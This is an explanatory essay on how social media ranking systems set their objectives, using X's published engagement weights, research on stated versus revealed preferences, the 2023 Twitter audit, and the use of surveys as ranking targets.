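# Replacing engagement with users' own preferences as the target of platform ranking systems

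## How a platform sets the objective of its ranking system

A social media feed is a list of posts that software selects and orders for one person at one moment. This software is called a recommender system or ranking system, and the company that runs the platform, the operator, decides how it works. Most large operators rank posts chiefly by predicted engagement. Engagement means an action that a user takes on a post, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. The posts at the top of the feed are roughly those that the system predicts will get the most engagement from the user. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates the switch to engagement ranking to 2016 for Twitter and Instagram and to 2021 for Reddit. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms.

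Operators want engagement mostly as a means to retention, that is, to users coming back, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023). Cunningham expects operators to choose retention wherever the two conflict.

The alternative to ranking by engagement is to rank by what users say they want. Whether that could work depends on survey methods, voting rules and who has power over the system. It also depends on an engineering choice about where in the ranking system the platform sets the objective. A platform can set it in more than one place, and changing it in one can leave the others unchanged.

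### What happens when a user opens the feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best concrete example because outsiders can read much of its code. The company first published the code in March 2023 and updated it heavily in 2025. In January 2026 it started a new repository, built around a prediction model that X adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. On 13 August 2026 it added the production settings, including the weights for each kind of engagement. Earlier releases had mostly lacked these settings. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carries a TechCrunch report that the August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger.

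When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the system first collects candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others search accounts the user doesn't follow for posts that resemble what the user has responded to. The resulting pool contains a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the August code. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words. A post that isn't in the pool after filtering cannot appear in the feed, however high it would have scored.

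Next, a neural network called Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will take each of about sixty actions on each candidate post, such as liking it, replying, reposting, copying the link, following the author, muting the author or reporting the post. It handles each candidate separately, so the predictions for one post do not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

The system then combines those numbers into one score per post using a formula called the value function. This formula contains most of what people mean by "the algorithm's objective."

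The system then makes several adjustments. A post whose predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones drops to the bottom. One post by a little-known author can move up to around fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being seen. When there are several posts by the same author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The last adjustment spreads out posts that are too similar. Fifty posts remain, a separate set of visibility rules removes some of them, and 35 are shown to the user with advertisements in between.

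### The value function

In its basic form the value function is a weighted sum:

$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $k$ on this post, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating $p_k$ from setting $w_k$. The estimate is a forecast that can be right or wrong, whereas the weight is the platform's judgement of what the action is worth, which no amount of data about likes can settle.

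The paper also describes a real change in weights. In 2023, X weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1 and a reply at 13.5. Its August 2026 settings keep the same weights for likes and reposts but reduce the weight of a reply to 5. In a hypothetical example, post A is a provocation that few people will like but a fair number will argue with, and post B is a good photograph.

| | p(like) | p(repost) | p(reply) | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5 |
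|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.435 | 0.180 |
| Post B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.345 | 0.260 |

Under the old weights, post A's score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.435, nearly all of it from the reply term. This places A, the provocation, above B, the photograph. The new weights reverse that order, although the user's predicted behaviour is the same in both columns. The switch happens at a reply weight of 9. Later adjustments can matter just as much. If B is the second post by its author in this batch, its score under the new weights falls from 0.260 to 0.1625, and A again ranks above it.

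Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every score, so a single weight is easy to misread on its own. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest list of the August settings. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives several of the same weights as of early December 2026, based on his own AI-assisted reading of each release.

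| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

X's ranking system gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, and within a day of the release people were repeating that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note on 14 August to explain why this is wrong. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to affect the score at all. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the like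 term adds 0.05 and the report term subtracts 0.0234.

The "not interested" row is the most relevant to users' wishes. X changed this weight four times between August and December, first by exactly 10 per cent, then by another 10 per cent, then slightly, then by 5 per cent. X seems to have been adjusting the weight and checking the results, though it does not say so in anything quoted here. "Not interested" came to count for more relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20, but for less relative to a like, whose weight rose faster. It was worth 86 likes in August and about 79 in December.

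The weights also vary between posts. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20. In late November, X also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, and it says it does not count predicted replies for labeled posts. Mick could not confirm that this rule was live, because its final switch is missing from the public code. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking system often has hundreds of such extra terms and exceptions, so the weighted sum is best understood as the main part of the system.

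In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The later release of August 2026 fills some of those gaps, most importantly the weights. It does not resolve Bekavac and Mayer's broader concern that nobody outside the company can confirm that the public code is the code in use.

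The weights also cannot fully explain a ranking. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, an article on the January release, the researcher Thickstun objects that ranking is increasingly determined inside neural networks that even X's own engineers cannot interpret. That seems right about the $p_k$, but the $w_k$ are still a short list of numbers that a person typed into a file, and they are the numbers a campaign for users' preferences would most obviously want to change.

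### Four levels of objective

Cunningham and colleagues name four senses in which "the platform maximises engagement" can be true.

Topline objectives, the highest level, are the goals of the whole company or of a large team, typically revenue, the number of daily active users, or a low share of views going to posts that break the rules. The next level is the goals that a team pursues over six to twelve months. The operator measures the effect of the team's changes by comparing users who receive them with a holdout, a group of users who do not. Launch objectives, the third level, apply to individual changes. Before releasing a change, engineers typically test it on some users for one or two weeks and check its effect on clicks, views and quality measures. The value function, which uses predicted clicks and replies, is the lowest level and the only one that operates each time somebody opens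 the app.

The levels can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group by three months. A team that judged launches by two weeks of watch time would have rejected the change, while a team with a longer-term goal would have kept it, even though both were considering the same value function.

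Influence mostly runs from a platform's higher goals down to its ranking weights. Many operators would use the weights that maximise long-term retention if they could find them, but Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments have to be large and long, so a team can try only a few combinations. Data from ordinary use mixes the effect of the weights with differences between users. In practice, someone has to choose the weights with the higher goals in mind and incomplete evidence about how to reach them.

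How much say users have in a ranking system depends partly on who sets the weights in its value function. Suppose an operator adds a term for the predicted answer to the survey question "was this post worth your time?" and sets its weight using weekly tests of daily active users. Users gain some real influence, because their answers now affect how posts are ranked. But if a larger weight reduces activity, the operator will lower it, and users have no say in that decision. X's "not interested" button already works in roughly this way, since users' taps help train the prediction but X sets its weight.

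Influence over only the top-level goal can be just as ineffective. Even if an operator sincerely adopts user satisfaction as a company goal, most ranking changes move satisfaction surveys too little for an experiment to detect, as the workshop participants agreed. One internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." A team that has to decide soon whether to launch a change will then look at the metrics that did move, which will be clicks and views.

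Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that X's engineers would consider code changes from outside the company, and that he liked the idea of an algorithm made "by the public". Anyone can now propose a different weight for replies, but X still chooses the test that the proposal must pass and the goal behind that test.

### Stated and revealed preference

X's formula relies almost entirely on revealed preference, an economics term for what an observer infers people want from what they do. Stated preference is what people say they want, whether in a survey answer, a setting or a written request. The two can differ. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of X whose central finding was that the For You ranking treats outrage as interest.

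Some signals are hard to classify. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement because it is a social gesture that other users can see and it does not directly determine what the user is shown next. They count "see less like this" as a user control, which is a command that directly changes what the system later ranks or shows. They treat item-level surveys, in which the operator asks a random sample of users about one post, as a separate category. Controls are always available, but only some people use them. Surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered an opinion.

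By that classification, a tap on "not interested" is a stated preference. But X's formula uses the predicted probability of that tap, for a viewer who has so far said nothing about the post, and X estimates it partly from the behaviour of similar people. This prediction is probably the closest thing to a user's stated wish in the published weights. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* made two sound points about the 2023 code. The large weight on negative feedback is good news, because users can improve their feeds by spending a little time on the button, but more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

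### Four things "redirecting" can mean

Proposals to let users set the objective tend to be called "user control", although they are quite different from one another. The two posts from the worked example help to distinguish them.

Users can change which posts are in the pool to be ranked, but doing so does not change the value function that ranks them. Muting a word removes posts that contain it, and following gardeners adds posts about gardening. A user who asks for more gardening will therefore see the gardening posts with the highest predicted engagement, which may well be arguments between gardeners about peat.

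X changed its weights when it cut the one for replies from 13.5 to 5, which moved the photograph above the provocation. On existing platforms, the operator nearly always makes such changes. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reports another case from July, in which X reordered the replies under a post to favour people the reader follows. A slider for the reply weight would let each user make the same kind of change.

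Some evidence suggests that changing the weights has less effect than one might expect. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 system, fitted the simulation to posts from the 2024 US election, and tried to reduce the extra exposure that the formula gives to posts linking to unreliable sources. Changing the weights did little and sometimes made the problem worse. Li and Gao attribute this to the formula's use of addition, which means that enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies. Low-credibility posts draw less of their engagement from replies (33 per cent, against 46 per cent for credible posts with the same total). Adding a threshold that holds a post's score down until the system predicts enough replies and quotations did help. These results come from a simulation that counts every reply as a sign of thought. That assumption may be wrong, but the point about addition does not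 depend on it.

A platform can make a more thorough change by replacing the quantity its ranking system predicts. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking purely for clicks and began to predict watch time as well; clicks fell at first, and retention later rose. Watch time is still a form of engagement, but a platform could replace a predicted reply with a predicted survey answer in the same way. The table for posts A and B would then need new columns, and we could infer little from the old ones about which post ranks first.

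Someone other than the platform can also do the ranking. X's licence lets anyone copy its ranking code, but, as one Slashdot commenter pointed out, the copy is of little use without access to X's users and their posts. Bluesky, a smaller network, does let outsiders build feeds from its posts. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents one of these feeds, MySky, which Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta released in September 2026. Anyone with a Bluesky account can log in, see how the feed ranks posts and change the ranking. Whoever runs the feed, rather than the network's operator, sets all four levels of the objective, from the weights up to the feed's purpose. Bluesky still controls the supply of posts and the permission to rank them.

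## What engagement data can and cannot say about users' wants

A serious argument for ranking by engagement is that people are unreliable about their own tastes. Someone says she would pay extra for healthy food and then buys a burger every time. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, uses a case like this to explain why economists and many psychologists trust what people choose (their revealed preference) over what they say, though he thinks this view is only partly true. If it were wholly true, there would be little point in replacing engagement, because the feed people scroll through longest would already be the feed they want.

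Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model mathematically how a platform can misjudge what users want when it infers this from their behaviour. They assume that the operator wants only to make its users happy, so the errors in their model do not come from pursuing profit. They compare the operator to a party host who sees a guest eat a whole bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

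### A user with two selves

In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time, and two parts of the user's mind respond to each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, but "impulsive self" and "reflective self" are easier to remember. The model has four quantities:

- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more. After that, items are worth nothing to it.
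- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Every item costs the user $W$, wanted or not.

A session lasts at least until the reflective self has had enough. On average this takes $1/(1-q)$ items, and each one brings a net gain of $v - W$. The user would now like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected session length $T$ and the expected utility $S$ are therefore

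$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$

$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$

The reflective self can foresee all this. If $E[S]$ would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. The user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
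| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 (would be 19) | 0 (would be −4) |

The operator sees only the session length. As it makes the feed more moreish, sessions get longer, which looks like success until the user abruptly quits. In this example, the session is 15 items long and the user's utility is exactly zero at $p = 5/6$, and the user quits just above that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the operator can vary, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. This would also explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

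More detailed records of session length would not let a platform tell whether users are better off. Suppose the average session grows from 11 items to 14. This could happen because $p$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, in which case the user's utility fell from 4 to 1. It could also happen because the feed became more interesting, so that the user now wants 13 items instead of 10, in which case utility rose from 4 to 5.5.

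Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive self. Suppose a user with $p = 0$ wants to mend a tap. Short, clear videos with $v = 3$ and $q = 0.5$ hold her for two items and give her a utility of 4. A drawn-out series with $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.8$ holds her for five items and gives her 2.5, so an operator that maximises engagement will show her the series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it is either more moreish or keeps people interested for longer while giving them less per item.

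The same reasoning shows that engagement is a good proxy when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Maximising session length then comes close to maximising utility. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill. A moderate increase in $p$ can also leave the user better off if the more moreish items are more enjoyable on reflection.

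### What other behaviour could add

An operator with engagement data usually has other behavioural data too, and some of it is more informative. In the model, the reflective self alone decides whether to open the app, so the number of people who come back is a better indicator of utility than the length of their sessions. A second user with better things to do, whose $W$ is 1.2, quits once $p$ passes about 0.71, while the first user stays and scrolls for longer than before. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign.

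This is a reason to prefer retention, as operators do, but retention is a coarse measure. The user in the table keeps coming back as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.83, even though the feed's benefit to them falls to zero over that range. Posts embedded in other sites also reach people who never decided to visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out what kind of content a platform has. An operator could add break reminders and see whether people leave at once, which would mean that many stayed only because they were hooked. It could turn on autoplay and see whether viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos. It could also survey people after their sessions and check whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction.

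Comparing long and short sessions on a single feed is riskier. For the row with $p = 0.8$, the formulas imply that satisfaction falls with session length up to about nine items and then rises, because very long sessions are mostly ones in which the reflective self stayed interested. An operator who noticed that the longest sessions were the most satisfying might conclude that the feed was fine, although it gives the average visitor a fifth of the satisfaction it could.

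It is less clear which actions on a real platform come from a user's impulsive self and which from the reflective self. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes behavioural data in general as dominated by fast, emotional reactions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) differs from Kleinberg and colleagues by having the reflective self decide whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decide for how long. On that view, a click is better evidence of a considered wish than watch time is. But retention rose after YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, which suggests the opposite. The answer probably differs between kinds of content, so an operator would have to find it out for each.

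Self-control may not be the whole problem. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a population in which most people like popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, and the system has to learn each user's type from their choices. Optimising for engagement can substantially reduce users' utility in this model, even though they have no inner conflict. If the platform is patient enough, showing everyone a mixture of popular and niche items at first achieves nearly the best possible utility and engagement together. So some of the harm comes from operators not exploring enough, which they could fix without asking users what they want.

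### The 2023 Twitter audit

None of these models includes measurements from a real feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured Twitter's feed in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. X has since rebuilt the ranking system, so the results describe a feed that no longer exists, but they are still useful because the study compared engagement ranking with users' own answers for the same people and the same tweets.

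The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to serve as a chronological baseline. On average, the two sets had 2.35 tweets in common.

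Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They recorded the emotions the tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also recorded the political leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and whether the tweet changed how they felt about the left and the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one. People could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 sets of answers.

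The effects below compare Twitter's ranking with the chronological timeline. They are given in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much participants' averages varied in the chronological timeline. The "out-group" is the political side the reader does not belong to.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
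| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards an author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking made participants' timelines angrier and more hostile than their choices of whom to follow would have. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, rather than the readers, judged the tweets. The ranking also made readers feel happier, angrier, more anxious and sadder. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that happy users come back.

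The last two rows are the most relevant to what users want. Twitter's engagement ranking did slightly better than no ranking for tweets in general but worse for political tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. One would expect this pattern if political tweets were unusually hard to stop reading.

The effects are modest, though. The supplement to the preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the raw averages on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". Political tweets averaged 0.519 in the chronological timeline and 0.465 in Twitter's engagement-based one. On balance, people wanted to see even the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose, though a little less than those in the chronological timeline.

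The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. The study measured how people felt just after reading particular tweets, and those feelings may not add up to a lasting change. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

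### The same tweets, ranked by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical feed from each person's stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets that the person had rated, scored each "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. They didn't need to predict any preferences because the person had already rated every tweet in the pool.

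Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, and fewer of its tweets attacked their authors' political opponents. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's out-group. Attacks on the reader's own side decreased, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

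Ranking by stated preferences could show people less of their political opponents, which is a real drawback, though it isn't clear how general this effect is. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion and found the opposite. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. This may be because people are more likely, on reflection, to endorse favouring their own political side than favouring their own race.

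The size of the pool of posts also matters. An operator chooses from thousands of posts, whereas this timeline drew on about twenty, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. Someone who would gladly read a civil conservative or a civil socialist can't show that preference if the pool contains only rude ones.

Ties were originally broken at random. With three possible scores and twenty tweets, at least seven tweets must share a score, so the rule for ties decides much of the feed. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side no longer rose. An operator can therefore rank by users' answers and still reduce hostility, but this adds a second goal that the users did not state.

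### What young adults engage with and what they choose

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the same gap in Americans aged 18 to 24, using news posts from Facebook. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Four of the posts were low quality: one from an unreliable outlet, one promoting a conspiracy theory and two from fiercely partisan pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed.

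Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but in the one-minute feed they engaged with good and bad sources about equally.

The study can't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it, so they excluded the four who did not, leaving a sample of 20. They also defined the gap generously, counting anyone who had engaged with a low-quality post of a kind to which they had given one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, and however the coins are divided, at least three posts get one or none. A person could therefore meet the definition without strongly objecting to the post.

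The interviews are more informative. Each of the twenty participants picked one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built that person's ideal feed from fifteen posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, Cohen's d = −0.669), so participants seem to have actively pushed popular posts down. Eleven participants named accuracy or trustworthiness as a value that should guide the feed, and five named entertainment.

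Four participants instead produced something close to engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves running a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know the American outlets well enough to tell which were reliable.

Unlike those in the Twitter audit, these feeds kept about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. One participant deliberately put Fox News and CNN next to each other. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers. But the Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to see more of, whereas the young adults said what would be good for somebody else, and it is easier to recommend opposing views than to read them. The young adults also worked from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced in advance.

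### Which preferences count as real

The main objection to stated preferences is that people describe the person they would like to be. Few people will tell a researcher that they want more conspiracy theories. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by never labelling the posts as good or bad and by having participants build a feed for an invented person. But people probably also give the answers they think are proper when they choose for an invented person. Survey wording and differences in who responds can distort the results further.

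The Twitter audit offers some evidence that participants were not answering just to look good. If they had been, they would presumably have asked for more views from across the political divide and less abuse of opponents. Instead, they asked for fewer opposing views and kept the abuse. Questions about one post may leave less room for posing than questions about an ideal feed.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether people benefit from getting what they say they would like to want. In the first stage, 898 people said how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. Two models, each trained on one set of answers, were then used to recommend a single article to each of 6,488 new participants. The comparison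 uses only the 2,504 cases in which the two models would have picked different articles. All rows except the first show participants' ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" pick | "Ideal" pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

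Both sides can cite these numbers. The "ideal" picks left people feeling better off, and participants said they would pay slightly more for the service that made them. The "actual" picks were more popular and more fun. Only the row about choosing to read records a choice rather than an opinion, and the "actual" picks did better there. Anyone who distrusts what people say about themselves will also distrust participants' claims that they would come back.

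The "actual" preferences in this experiment were also survey answers. Khambatta and colleagues got two different sets of recommendations by changing one word in a question, so an operator that follows stated preferences still has to choose which ones.

The other common objection is that people don't know what they want until they have tried it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) reports good evidence of this from a study with 400 people. Participants described the feed they wanted, and software built it from Bluesky posts. Some were then interviewed by a language model about cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. Of these, 48 per cent preferred the feed produced after the interview, and 29 per cent preferred the one based on their original description. Others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions by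 themselves, and they split almost evenly between the old feed and the new one. People's first descriptions evidently leave out some of what they want, and more effort alone does not improve them much.

Users' wishes also change. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asked brief questions about their preferences while they scrolled. Over ten days, its users revised their stated preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to take the initiative. By the end, 49.3 per cent of the videos in their feeds were ones they wanted, compared with 20.3 per cent in the other group. Only 15 people took part, and frequent questions are bound to produce frequent revisions. Still, the better match suggests that many of the revisions were improvements.

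Untested wishes are at least as much of a problem for revealed preference as for stated preference, because people can only click on what the feed shows them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats this as a question of design. In its model, people learn their tastes from what they consume, and they learn most when they encounter each good separately. If two goods always come together, people cannot tell which one they like. Someone whose feed shows politics only as quarrels cannot tell whether she dislikes politics or quarrelling, so neither her clicks nor her survey answers can show which it is.

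More data cannot resolve the disagreement over which preferences are a user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but does not show it. The readers who got their "ideal" article enjoyed it half a point less, and someone who reads the news to relax might reasonably prefer the extra enjoyment. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from an AI research centre at Berkeley, summarises an argument by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani that people's choices reveal neither what they want nor what is best for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and dispute that satisfying preferences can justify recommender systems.

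The case for asking users needs only the weaker claim that their answers contain information their behaviour lacks. The political tweets in the Twitter audit are a fair example, since time spent had given Twitter no reason to think anything was wrong with them. Behaviour also contains information that answers lack, because people often cannot describe a feed they would turn out to like. An operator would do best to use both, and would then have to decide how much weight to give a "no" in a survey relative to a click.

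## Turning survey answers into a ranking target

To weigh survey answers against clicks, an operator needs a numerical estimate of how each user would answer about each candidate post, even though many users have never answered a survey. Operators usually start with an item-level survey and correct for the people who ignore the question. They then train a survey prediction model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded, and add the prediction to the value function as a term. Of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, five said they already used surveys this way.

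### Asking about one post

The rule for when to ask a survey question determines which posts can get a bad rating. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). By then the viewer has seen enough to judge, but Kuaishou never asks about the videos people swipe away after two seconds, which may well be the ones they liked least.

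Wording matters too. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them and when asked whether it would anger other people. Participants also found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low standard that most posts meet. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave viewers who were reluctant to be negative four answers to choose from.

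Operators have a lot of discretion in how they word survey questions. Several platforms tried questions until they found ones whose answers matched their existing quality measures. An operator can look for what Cunningham and colleagues call "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". A survey chosen this way partly reflects a judgement the operator had already made.

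### Correcting for people who don't answer

Most people ignore survey questions. Kuaishou shows one on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average response rate of 0.75 per cent for online surveys. The few who respond may have different tastes from the rest, in which case a model trained on their answers would serve everyone else badly.

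TikTok handles this with a second model, described in *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), that estimates how likely a given user is to answer a given survey. One of the model's most important inputs is the number of surveys the user has answered before. TikTok then weights each answer by one divided by the estimated probability, a method known as inverse propensity weighting.

Suppose a platform shows 1,000 surveys to keen users, who answer 10 per cent of them, and 1,000 to reluctant users, who answer 1 per cent. Of the 100 keen answers, 60 are "satisfied", as are 8 of the 10 reluctant answers. The raw share of satisfied answers is 68 out of 110, or 62 per cent. If each answer is weighted by the inverse of its group's response rate, keen answers count 10 times and reluctant answers 100 times, and the share becomes (600 + 800) / 2,000, or 70 per cent. The weighted figure is the better estimate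 if the ten reluctant users who answered are typical of the thousand, but changing just one of their answers would move it by five points.

At TikTok, the correction made predictions more accurate. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the satisfaction survey, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766, and among the quarter of users least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. But Yu and colleagues could test the model only on answers they received, so these results don't measure its accuracy for people who never answer. Weighting also can't help when users' opinions themselves affect whether they respond, as when two users look identical in the data but only the annoyed one replies.

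### Predicting the missing answers

Kuaishou's two rates together give at most one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer about once every 50 days. Even if users answered every survey, the platform would still have to predict their answers, because it has to rank a post before the user can see and judge it.

*Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) gives a simple example of predicting survey answers. Facebook asked some users to list their closest friends, looked for patterns in those friendships, such as being tagged in the same photos or checking in at the same places, and used the patterns to guess who everyone else's closest friends were. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, says that guessing a survey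 answer sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as guessing a click.

How good the guesses are is another matter. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, though it could do better in certain cases. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages and call the correlation $r$, the expected answer is

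$E[z_{\text{answer}}] = r \, z_{\text{prediction}}$

A post that the model places 2 standard deviations above average is therefore expected to be only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, people would prefer that post about 61 per cent of the time to one with an average prediction.

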